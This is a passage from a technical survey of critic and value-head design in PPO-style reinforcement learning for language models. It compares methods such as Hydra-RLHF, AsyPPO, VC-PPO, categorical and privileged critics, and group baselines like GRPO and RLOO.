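| Hydra, separate adapters | 1 | 2 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Hydra, one shared adapter | 1 | 1 | 46.5 | 47.5 |

One base network seems to be as good as four only if it is large enough. Training language and reward together didn't change the win rate of the fine-tuned Llama model, but it lowered the smaller OPT model's win rate by more than 5 points. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that 1.3 billion parameters are too few for both tasks. They attribute Hydra's lead over ordinary PPO on Llama to a better reward model, so the lead isn't evidence that sharing helps the policy.

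Sharing the adapter did worse on average with both models. For Llama, the gap was widest on summarisation, where the shared adapter scored 43.1 against 61.6. On questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, it scored 40.4 against 55.4, and the policy learned to repeat its answers. The shared adapter was slightly ahead on a set of chatbot data, with 52.1 against 51.0. Santacroce and colleagues found sharing highly unstable and needed several attempts to find settings that worked.

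They speculate that combining the two models amplified PPO's usual instability. But the shared version also had half as many adapter parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer parameters from interference between the two losses. In practice, separate adapters are the easy choice, because the second one added only 1.6 GB and about 1.5 seconds per sample.

### How policy and value interfere

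The three-token example from earlier shows how a value loss can change a policy. Suppose again that the hidden state is a single number, $h=1$, and that the rows of the policy head are 1, 0 and −1, which gives token probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A value head uses the same hidden state and predicts $h-0.4=0.6$. The response fails, so the return is 0. A gradient step of size 1 on the squared-error loss, applied to the hidden state, lowers $h$ by 0.6 and makes the prediction match the return.

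It also changes the token probabilities to 0.472, 0.316 and 0.212. The third token has become more than twice as likely, even though the update didn't use the policy gradient. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so it can more easily support both outputs, but the value loss has no term that keeps the policy from changing. The value loss can also dominate the updates to the shared layers if the returns are large. To handle changes in the scale of the value function's targets, Perez and colleagues used PopArt, which rescales the targets during training.

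Developers could stop the value gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The value head could then use only the information that the policy's hidden states happen to contain. This gives up the main benefit of sharing, which is that features learned for one task can help with the other.

Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly in agents that play video games. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) proposes separate policy and value networks with occasional transfer between them. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the method as having two phases. In the first, the two networks train separately on several batches of play. In the second, an extra value head on the policy network learns to predict the returns from all of those batches. This gives the policy network features useful for predicting returns, while a penalty on changes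 to its outputs preserves its behaviour. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the method needed significantly less play than PPO to reach the same performance.

Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, suggest that the interference arises because the policy gradient is much noisier than the value gradient. They measured the length of each gradient's random part relative to the true gradient. Averaged over three Atari games, the ratio was 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value function, a 12.6-fold difference. In shared layers, the policy's noise can drown out what the value function is learning.

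In one experiment, networks learned two curves at once, a sine and a cosine, from noisy samples. As the noise on one curve grew, a network with shared layers eventually did worse on the other curve too, while two separate networks with the same total number of parameters did not. The effect was absent in shallower networks, so sharing layers doesn't always cause it.

Their algorithm, also called DNA, trains separate policy and value networks and then teaches the policy network to reproduce the value network's predictions, again with a penalty on changes to the policy. It clearly outperformed PPO and phasic policy gradient on a benchmark of five Atari games when every method had about 3.5 million parameters. Separate networks also allowed separate settings. Large batches suited the noisy policy gradient, and small ones the value function. The best $\lambda$ in generalised advantage estimation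 was 0.8 for the policy's advantages and 0.95 for the value targets. These settings contributed to DNA's results, so reduced interference can't explain the whole improvement.

It's unclear how far this carries over to language models. The game-playing networks were tiny and learned their features from scratch, whereas a language model starts with rich features from pretraining. The instability of Hydra-RLHF's shared adapter is consistent with interference. But sharing can work, since Sparrow improved substantially with its policy and value function sharing 16 trained layers.

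### Separate critics, large and small

PPO for language models now usually uses a separate critic as large as the policy. This avoids interference between the two but takes a lot of memory and compute. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR 2026), Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues asked whether the critic could be much smaller, since pretraining gives even a small language model useful features.

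A single critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, though less than a full-size critic did. A critic with 1.7 billion parameters could train an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a critic with 4 billion.

Averaging the predictions of two small critics barely helped when both started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same responses, because they made nearly the same errors. Liu and colleagues then split the responses to each prompt into two halves and trained each critic on a different half. Both critics still trained on every prompt, but their predictions differed enough for averaging to correct some of the errors. Using more than two critics helped little further, while using larger critics kept improving the results.

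The full method, AsyPPO, also uses the disagreement between the critics, which a single value head cannot provide. It drops the advantages of the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. It also excludes the 20% on which they disagree most from the entropy bonus. Many of these are adverbs and interjections, where more randomness wouldn't help the policy explore different solutions.

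With these additions, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics were enough to train the 14-billion-parameter policy. AsyPPO outperformed PPO with a full-size critic by more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% for policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the 14-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was about 3 points higher than with GRPO. Peak memory was 20% lower than with a full-size critic, but a training step of roughly 800 seconds was only about 20 seconds shorter.

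The results show that a critic can be much smaller than its policy without holding training back, at least for Qwen3 models and responses of up to 8,000 tokens. They don't show that small critics predict returns better than a large one, because the comparison with ordinary PPO mixes the effect of smaller critics with that of the two changes to the policy's loss, each of which added 6 or 7 points in separate tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more random seeds would make their conclusions firmer.

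### One value head for each reward

Many training runs combine several rewards. A search agent, for example, might earn 1 for a correct answer and lose 0.1 for each search. The usual value head predicts the total. *Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, instead puts one value head per reward on a single critic, which takes less compute than training a separate critic for each.

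Suppose the heads predict 0.7 for the answer and −0.2 for the searches. The agent then searches four more times and answers correctly, so the returns are 1 and −0.4. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages are 0.3 for the answer and −0.2 for the searches. A single head that predicted the total of 0.5 would have given an advantage of 0.1, which is the sum of the two advantages.

If the algorithm simply adds the advantages, separate heads can help only by making the predictions more accurate. The ICML paper gives a theoretical reason to expect this by proving that the multi-head loss has a lower irreducible error than the single-head loss. Irreducible error comes from randomness in the returns, which no prediction can remove. Lowering it makes the training signal less noisy but doesn't necessarily make the predictions more accurate. In PPO training on mathematics and multi-turn search tasks, the separate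 heads consistently improved both the critic and the policy.

Separate value heads are also useful when the algorithm treats the rewards differently, because a single head would merge them into one number. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses a multi-head critic to compute an advantage for each reward. The algorithm can then detect when two rewards push the policy in conflicting directions, and it gives the robot's main task priority over secondary terms that regularise its behaviour.

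Extra value heads can also follow the structure of the policy. Some language models have additional modules that predict tokens further ahead. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) attaches a value head to each of these modules and uses a weighted average of the heads' predictions as the baseline, with learned weights.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses one output for two purposes. It freezes a critic from an earlier PPO run on mathematics, calibrates its predictions, and uses them as both the baseline and the only reward, so this stage of training needs no verifier. When the critic's prediction served as a continuous reward, the policy at first outperformed one trained by PPO with a verifier, but later lost the gain.

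## Why value heads go wrong and how they are repaired

A value head does not have to be accurate for training to work. At $\lambda=1$, its errors only add noise to the policy's updates. But when developers first applied PPO to long chains of reasoning, models often got worse. Researchers have since traced much of this decline to how value heads are initialized, what they learn from and how their errors affect the policy.

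### Starting from a reward model

In training on human feedback, developers usually started the value model as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score a response only at its last token. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the reward model gives lower scores at earlier tokens, which they attribute to the text being less complete there.

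Such a value model predicts too low a chance of success early in a response, and at a low $\lambda$ training then favours stopping early. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 throughout, but the prediction is 0.1 at token 1,000 and rises steadily to 0.5 at token 5,000. If the policy stops at token 1,000, its last token has an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it continues, each token raises the prediction by 0.0001, and at $\lambda=0.95$ these increases add up to an advantage of only 0.002, so training favours stopping even though both choices are equally likely to succeed. At $\lambda=1$, both would have an average advantage of 0.4.

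Yuan and colleagues saw responses shorten in this way, and accuracy fall, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their repair is value pretraining, in which a fixed policy generates responses and the value model trains on the actual returns until its loss levels off. They start reinforcement learning of the policy only after that.

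With this change, response length no longer collapsed. The pretraining loss dropped quickly while the predictions moved into the right range, then more slowly as the value model learned which tokens help. Stopping pretraining after the quick drop lost much of the benefit. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining and 30.1% with 100. It was 25.1% with 150 pretraining steps, perhaps because the value model had begun to overfit.

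### A reward that fades with distance

At $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward has very little weight 100 tokens earlier, and 1,000 tokens earlier its weight is about $5\times10^{-23}$. If the value head's targets use the same $\lambda$, its predictions at early tokens are trained almost entirely on its predictions at later tokens, so information about the actual outcome takes many updates to reach them.

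Yuan and colleagues therefore use two settings, $\lambda=1$ for the value targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. Together with value pretraining, this makes up their method, VC-PPO. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO reached 5.6% on AIME. VC-PPO's score depended on the policy's $\lambda$:

| λ for the policy (λ = 1 for the value targets) | AIME accuracy |
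|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

Yuan and colleagues highlight a larger improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the VC-PPO run in that comparison had twice the context length of this PPO run.

In their test of separate settings, going back to a single $\lambda$ lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 29.4%. The table's last row, where both settings are 1, has the same score, so the test seems to show that the policy benefits from a lower $\lambda$. It provides little evidence about whether a low $\lambda$ harms the value head. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested this more directly by keeping the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.99 and raising only the critic's from 0.99 to 1, which made training steadier and faster.

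Yuan and colleagues also argue that a value function trained with a different $\lambda$ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy gradient, which is true of its prediction before a token, used as the baseline. Its predictions after the token depend on which token the policy chose, so their errors bias the update whenever the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1.

A fixed $\lambda$ also treats short and long responses very differently. VAPO (2025), a follow-up to VC-PPO with many of the same authors, ties the policy's setting to the response length $L$:

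$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The last TD error, which contains the reward, then reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length, which is 8% for $\alpha=0.4$ and 51% for $\alpha=1.5$. Qi and colleagues compared the options on a small set of problems. A fixed setting of 0.99 gave the fastest learning on the training problems, but accuracy on AIME problems outside the training set soon declined. A setting of 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-dependent rule with $\alpha=0.4$ gave the best compromise.

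### Explained variance and critic warm-up

The usual measure of a value head during training is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat G-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat G)},$$

where $\hat G$ is the target and $V$ the prediction. If the policy succeeds from half of all prefixes 90% of the time and from the other half 10% of the time, the returns have a variance of 0.25. A value head that always predicts 0.5 has an explained variance of 0. One that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 correctly leaves a variance of 0.09, so its explained variance is 0.64. A perfect value head therefore normally scores below 1, since it can't foresee chance. A negative score means that subtracting the predictions makes the advantages noisier than the raw returns. The measure also misses one kind of error completely, because adding the same constant to every prediction leaves it unchanged.

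Explained variance is informative only when measured against the reward that the response actually earned. With $\lambda$ below 1, the target includes the value head's own earlier prediction, which is easy to reproduce even if it was wrong. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with $\lambda=0.99$, explained variance against such targets rose quickly to nearly 1 while training remained unstable.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used explained variance to track a critic with 122 billion parameters. T1 is a Tencent agent that works in a computer terminal, sometimes for more than 300 turns per task. It makes only one attempt at each task per training step, so the critic is the only available baseline. In a first run, the critic started without warm-up and had an explained variance of −33.6, so its errors had almost 35 times the variance of the returns. Explained variance was negative at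 30 of the 58 recorded steps.

The main T1 run started with a critic that had already trained for one pass over a separate set of about 15,000 tasks. After two batches of recalibration, the critic's explained variance was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Comparing this run with the cold-critic run overstates the effect of the warm-up, because the two runs also used different tasks and rewards. The cold critic predicted pass or fail, while the warm one predicted the number of checks passed, divided by 20.

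### A new head on a trained trunk

A critic is usually a pretrained language model (the trunk) with a new linear layer (the head) on top, $V=w^\top h$. If the prediction misses the return by $e$, the gradient of the squared-error loss is $e\,h$ for the head's weights $w$ and $e\,w$ for the hidden state $h$, through which it reaches the trunk. Most of the gradient falls on the head because $h$ has large entries and $w$ is small. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the head's 2,048 weights accounted for over 99% of the squared length of the gradient during the first ten updates of a model with 35 billion parameters.

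This affects the trunk through gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. The gradient's length averaged about 14.5 in the early updates. At that length, a threshold of 1 shrinks the whole gradient, including the trunk's small share, by a factor of 14.5. Shen and colleagues raised the threshold from 1 to 10, which cut the proportion of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%. They also started the head with smaller random weights, using a standard deviation of 1/(hidden size + 1).

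The smaller weights helped at the start. In the first 20 updates, the average loss was 0.45 with the smaller weights and 0.72 with the larger ones, which had a standard deviation of 0.01. The rewards were 1 and −1, so a critic that always predicted 0 would have had a loss of 0.5, lower than the critic with the larger weights. By the end of pretraining, the losses had fallen to 0.21 with the smaller weights and 0.24 with the larger ones.

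The evidence for changing the gradient-clipping threshold is weaker. The final loss was 0.20 with a threshold of 1, a threshold of 10 and no clipping. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it may largely cancel the effect of clipping when clipping shrinks the gradients by a constant factor.

### A critic that falls behind the policy

As the policy improves, the critic's training data go out of date. Suppose the policy's success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 50% while the critic still predicts 0.2. Successes get an advantage of 0.8 and failures get −0.2, whereas an up-to-date critic would give 0.5 and −0.5. The average squared advantage is 0.34 instead of 0.25, so the updates are noisier. When $\lambda<1$, outdated predictions later in the response also bias the updates.

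The simplest repair is to make the critic learn faster. Yuan and colleagues set its learning rate at twice the policy's. Shen and colleagues set it at five times the policy's and train the critic on each batch twice and the policy once. The T1 team lists learning rates with a critic-to-policy ratio of 15, although the introduction to their paper gives the ratio as 30. In their trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11.

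Shen and colleagues also pretrained the critic on responses from several policies of different strength, to prepare it for the policies that emerge later in training. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than about 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses would learn that very long responses are nearly always wrong.

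This critic predicted returns better early on, but its advantage shrank during training. The final policies averaged 80.8 and 79.9 across seven benchmarks. The broader data also contained almost ten times as many tokens, so even this small gain may be partly due to the amount of data.

DVPO (Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) takes the opposite approach and freezes a pretrained value model. This avoids training a critic alongside the policy and removes the instability of two networks adapting to each other. Shen and colleagues' figures show the risk on long reasoning tasks, where a critic frozen at the start would keep predicting failure for long responses even after most of them succeed. Huang and colleagues tested DVPO on chat, where the policy's chance of success may change less.

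### Missing failures and noisy prompts

Many systems cut off responses at a length limit and leave them out of training, because the reward for an unfinished response is a poor measure of its reasoning. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can bias a critic. Suppose the policy finishes half of its responses to a prompt, and finished responses receive an average reward of 0.8 while the rest receive 0. The prompt's true value is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished responses learns 0.8. Finished responses then have an average advantage of 0, instead of the 0.4 they would have with the correct value, so training does not encourage the policy to finish.

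In a coding experiment with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, dropping unfinished responses from the training of both the policy and the critic drove the share of unfinished responses towards 100%. The reward among finished responses kept improving, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the problem. Zhou and colleagues fix this by dropping unfinished responses from the policy's updates but keeping them in the critic's.

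Zhou and colleagues also found that prompts with unpredictable returns dominate the critic's updates. For a linear value head, the average squared gradient on a prompt is proportional to the squared prediction error plus the variance of the returns. Once the predictions are good, nearly all that remains is the variance. This is 0.25 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 0.02 for one that it solves 98% of the time. The first prompt therefore contributes about 13 times as much, and almost all of that is noise. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns, which evens out the noise across prompts without changing the best prediction for each. Estimating that standard deviation takes 16 or 32 responses per prompt, so the method gives up one benefit of a critic, the ability to work with a single response.

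Finally, they split each batch into four parts for the critic and clip each part's gradient separately, so an extreme return can shrink only the update from its own quarter of the batch. They rely on clipping and keep the threshold at 1, whereas Shen and colleagues raised theirs so that gradients would rarely be clipped.

With all three changes, training remained stable on coding, mathematics and search tasks. The best scores were 1.9, 1.5 and 3.7 points above those of ordinary PPO. VAPO and every other method in the comparison collapsed on at least one task. Most of these results come from single runs, but Zhou and colleagues repeated the coding experiment three times. Their method never collapsed in these runs, while PPO with only the first change collapsed twice.

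### Predictions that flatten along a response

A critic can distinguish good responses from bad ones and still miss the point at which a response goes wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this value flattening. They cut off responses from a 4-billion-parameter model at 19 points and had the policy complete each prefix 128 to 256 times. The measured success rate often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. In a simple maze game, where they could calculate the true values, the predictions also became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

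They propose two causes. At $\lambda=1$ with a single final reward $R$, every token in a response has the same target, and the average squared error over $T$ tokens splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(V_t-R)^2=(\bar V-R)^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(V_t-\bar V)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is the average prediction. The second part penalises any variation within the response. For a successful response with predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the two parts are 0.25 and 0.087. Predicting 0.5 throughout would remove the second part and lower the loss.

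This explanation is incomplete, because over enough responses the squared error is still smallest when every prediction equals the true value. The penalty therefore doesn't change what a critic would learn from unlimited data, but it matters in practice because data are limited. A single response doesn't show which of its prefixes was better, so the critic can learn that only by comparing different responses.

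The second proposed cause is repetition. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so they have similar hidden states and produce similar gradients. Thousands of near-identical updates push the value head's predictions for these prefixes towards the same number.

Li and colleagues repair the critic by applying the value loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The critic still predicts a value at every token. Its error in tracking changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

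The location of the points was crucial. Three random points gave 36.6% accuracy, slightly worse than using every token, so sparse training alone does not explain the gain. Leaving out the extra point near the end lowered accuracy only to 44.1%, but raised the measured rate of repetitive output from 1.1% to 18.3%. Covering the late part of a response therefore seems to matter at least as much as avoiding repetition.

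### Bounded and categorical outputs

A linear value head can predict a success probability of 1.4 or −0.3. Qi and colleagues prevent this by passing its output $z$ through a curve that stays within the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the prediction is

$$V=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z.$$

One test of the bounded value head used 1,460 problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should bring the training reward close to 1. With $\lambda=0.99$ for both networks, the reward approached 1 with the bounded head, but training was unstable with the unbounded head. On a set of 40,300 problems, removing the bound slowed training and lowered accuracy on AIME.

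Two of their other repairs change the policy update. With ordinary PPO, the reward collapsed even at $\lambda=1$, and changing the clipping rule to limit the absolute change in a token's probability fixed this. Some failures that seem to come from the critic may therefore come from PPO's probability ratio. They also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. If a policy succeeds 98% of the time and the critic correctly predicts 0.98, a success has an advantage of 0.02 and a failure −0.98. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.14 turns these into 0.14 and −7, which makes the updates larger when they should be getting smaller.

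*Start Classifying* uses a categorical critic, which divides the range of returns into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each, much as a policy head does for tokens. The target for each return is a narrow bell curve centred on it and spread over neighbouring bins, and the loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction. The value is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities, and the rest of PPO stays the same.

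On prefixes where the policy had less than a 50% chance of success, the Brier score (an average squared error) was 0.296 for an ordinary critic and 0.121 for the categorical one. Overestimates on these prefixes are harmful because they enlarge the penalty for failing and shrink the reward for a rare success. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 38.5% to 48.1%.

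The gain appears to come from spreading the target over neighbouring bins, since extra outputs alone do not explain it. Splitting the target between the two nearest bins gave 17.6% accuracy, while putting it all in a single bin gave 14.9%, below the ordinary critic's. Using only two bins, for success and failure, gave 15.5%. Training with the categorical critic can still collapse, as it did with several methods in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, including this one.

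*Start Classifying* also treats balanced advantages as a sign of a good critic. With the ordinary critic, the average advantage was −0.60 for failures and 0.23 for successes, while with the categorical critic it was about −0.46 and 0.46. This balance is weaker evidence than the prediction errors, because even a perfect critic can give unbalanced advantages. From a prefix with a 90% chance of success, for example, it gives 0.1 to a success and −0.9 to a failure.

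### Critics that reason before they answer

An ordinary critic judges a half-finished proof in one pass through the network, which Shan and colleagues argue is too little computation. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only a class of problems that most researchers believe is much smaller than the class solvable in polynomial time. Computing some value functions is among the hardest problems in the larger class. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, but making the network larger does not.

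Their experiment fits the argument. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, ten times at each size. The errors were about the same at every size and varied a lot between runs. Their alternative, GenAC, keeps the language-model head and writes out an assessment of the partial solution, followed by a score from 0 to 10. The score is then converted to a value between 0 and 1. GenAC's predictions improved with size and varied less. In reinforcement learning, it overtook the ordinary critic later in training.

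The theory concerns the hardest cases and may have little bearing on typical mathematics problems. The evidence on critic size is also mixed. Liu and colleagues got better policies from larger critics, and Shen and colleagues saw a lower and steadier loss in a 397-billion-parameter critic than in a 35-billion-parameter one, although each critic was trained on its own data.

Generating written assessments also takes a lot of compute, so GenAC splits a response into segments and estimates a value only at their boundaries. The critic scores in whole numbers, so it can miss a change of a few percentage points. It first learns the format by imitating assessments written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning to match actual returns.

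### Critics that see what the policy cannot

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the finished model won't have. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) call such a critic a privileged value function. The critics they train receive the correct answer, the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle, or the policy's other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards.

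It may seem that this must leak the answer into the policy, but the critic only supplies a baseline. Let $h$ be the prefix, $y$ the next token and $z$ the extra information. If $z$ is independent of $y$ given $h$, the baseline's average contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(h,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)\mid h\right]
=\mathbb{E}\left[b(h,z)\mid h\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)\mid h\right]=0.$$

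The second factor is zero for the same reason as with an ordinary baseline. A reference answer meets the condition because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything. Other responses that the policy sampled separately also meet it.

Giving the critic information that depends on the chosen token can bias the policy gradient, and a critic that could predict the outcome exactly would make every advantage zero. The critic's input therefore cannot include later tokens, the response's own reward or a verifier's comments on the finished response. In an agent task, the input can include the environment's hidden state from before an action, but not from after it.

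The proof also assumes $\lambda=1$. At lower settings, errors in a privileged critic's later predictions bias the update, just as an ordinary critic's do.

Extra information, such as the correct answer or other sampled responses, helps a critic by making its prediction easier. Without the solution to a Sudoku, for example, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to judge a move. A perfect critic would often not need this information, because the prompt already determines the correct answer, and a critic that knows the policy exactly learns nothing from separately sampled responses about how the current one will end.

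Venkatraman and colleagues compared ordinary and privileged critics in four experiments, each with two or three seeds, using a 4-billion-parameter policy and $\lambda=1$. The privileged critic led to higher rewards in all four, and the gain was largest on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn.

Qi and colleagues had more varied results. On their large set of mathematics problems, showing the critic the reference answer improved both its predictions and the policy. On the small set, it made accuracy on AIME rise faster but peak earlier and then fall, a sign of overfitting. An unbiased gradient doesn't prevent this, because it still points towards higher reward on the training problems. When a language model graded responses against a list of criteria, showing the critic that list raised explained variance but did not improve the policy.

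### What counts as a good value head

Better value predictions often don't improve the policy. In the T1 team's trials, reward stayed flat while explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11. In Zhou and colleagues' coding experiment, the categorical critic's explained variance approached 1 only after its policy had collapsed.

Explained variance also depends on which prompts are in the batch. Shen and colleagues trained one policy with several responses per prompt and another with one response per prompt. The critic's explained variance was 0.37 in the first run and 0.67 in the second, but the policies' benchmark averages were almost the same, at 80.5 and 80.9. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a worse critic, because the first run discarded every prompt on which all responses succeeded or all failed, and those are the easiest to predict.

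Measuring the critic's accuracy against fresh continuations avoids most of these problems. It reveals a constant error and can show whether the critic's estimates track changes within a response. But Li and colleagues' test on 64 responses required between 156,000 and 311,000 continuations, so developers can run such tests only occasionally.

How much the critic's accuracy matters depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda = 1$, a policy that already trains on large batches may gain little from a better critic, but at lower values the critic must be accurate within a response. The quality of the final policy at equal compute is the better basis for choosing a method, since nobody uses the critic after training. However, a higher policy score doesn't show that the critic improved, because it can also come from the clipping rule, the data or the random seed. A convincing case for a new critic needs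 to measure both critic accuracy and policy quality, with the policy's training otherwise unchanged. *Start Classifying* comes closest to this standard, although it tested only Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

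## Whether a value head is needed at all

A baseline can be computed without a trained network. GRPO uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, and it replaced critic-based PPO in much of the training of reasoning models. In 2026 some developers of long-running agents went back to critics. There are few controlled comparisons, and their results conflict.

### The group average as a baseline

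Suppose the policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, with rewards $R_1$ to $R_K$. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to training on human preferences, compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

GRPO subtracts the average $\mu$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

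$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Neither formula has parameters to train. If the first of four responses is correct and the others are wrong, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, which gives these advantages:

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group average | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.73 |
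| Each of the other three | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

Lambert points out that leaving a response out of its own baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient is exactly unbiased. Including the response does little harm if all groups are the same size, because it shrinks the gradient by the same factor for every prompt and doesn't change its direction. The leave-one-out advantages are $K/(K-1)$ times those computed with the plain group average, or 4/3 times the values in the previous column of the table.

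Dividing by $\sigma$ matters more, because $\sigma$ differs between prompts. In a large group, the division doubles the advantages for a prompt the policy solves half the time and multiplies them by about 7 for a prompt it solves 2% or 98% of the time. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than maximising the average reward would.

Even a small group of responses gives a baseline for the prompt that is hard to improve on. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the average squared advantage is $p(1-p)$ with the exact value as baseline and $p(1-p)\,K/(K-1)$ with the leave-one-out average of $K$ responses. For eight responses, the leave-one-out figure is only 14% higher. A critic whose prediction is wrong by $e$ adds $e^2$ to $p(1-p)$. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the critic has to be within 0.19 of the true value to do better than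 a group of eight. A well-trained critic can manage that, but a newly initialized or outdated one may not. A group average needs no training and avoids the memory and computation that a second model needs.

### One number for the whole response

The group method gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the example, all the tokens of the first response get an advantage of 1 under leave-one-out, including those in any mistaken step that the policy later corrected. As with PPO at $\lambda=1$, the estimate is right on average but noisy.

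Suppose the policy solves a prompt 25% of the time, and one response reaches a point from which it will succeed 95% of the time. With the prompt's value of 0.25 as the baseline, as in the group method, the average squared advantage of the next token is 0.54. With the correct value of 0.95, it is 0.05, about eleven times smaller. The tokens after that point can do little to change the outcome, but the group method still weights them as heavily as the tokens before it.

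A group in which all rewards are equal produces no update, because every advantage is zero. With eight responses per group, all of them fail 43% of the time if the policy's success rate on the prompt is 10%, and 92% of the time if it is 1%. At the 10% rate, a critic that predicts 0.1 would still give each failure an advantage of −0.1. The expected gradient is the same with either baseline if GRPO's division by $\sigma$ is left out, so the critic adds no information about how to solve the problem. It does let the policy learn a little from responses that the group method generates but does not use.

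### What the experiments of 2024 showed

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO's critic solves a problem that hardly arises in training on human feedback. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its policy gradients are less noisy than those of an agent that starts from random weights, and reducing the noise further is not worth the added bias. They tested this by varying $\lambda$ in generalised advantage estimation. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0.

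The best run used $\lambda=1$, which is equivalent to the vanilla policy gradient, where each token is weighted by the full return from that token onwards minus a learned value. This method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate in the main comparisons, which covered that dataset and summarising Reddit posts. Because it keeps a learned baseline, its lead is evidence against replacing rewards with predictions, but little evidence about whether such a baseline is useful. RLOO, which has no value model and treats the whole response as a single action, also beat PPO on every dataset and model.

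*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) keeps PPO's credit for individual steps but replaces the value network with extra samples. From the start of each reasoning step, the policy finishes the response several times, and the method averages the rewards. A step's advantage is the average reward of completions started just after it minus the average for those started just before it. This is easy with language because feeding the partial text back into the model restores the state exactly.

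The sampled values also provided a check on PPO's value network. On mathematics problems, the network often gave unfinished solutions inaccurate values and ranked alternative next steps only slightly better than chance. Most steps had almost no effect on the probability of success, so the network needed to identify the few that did.

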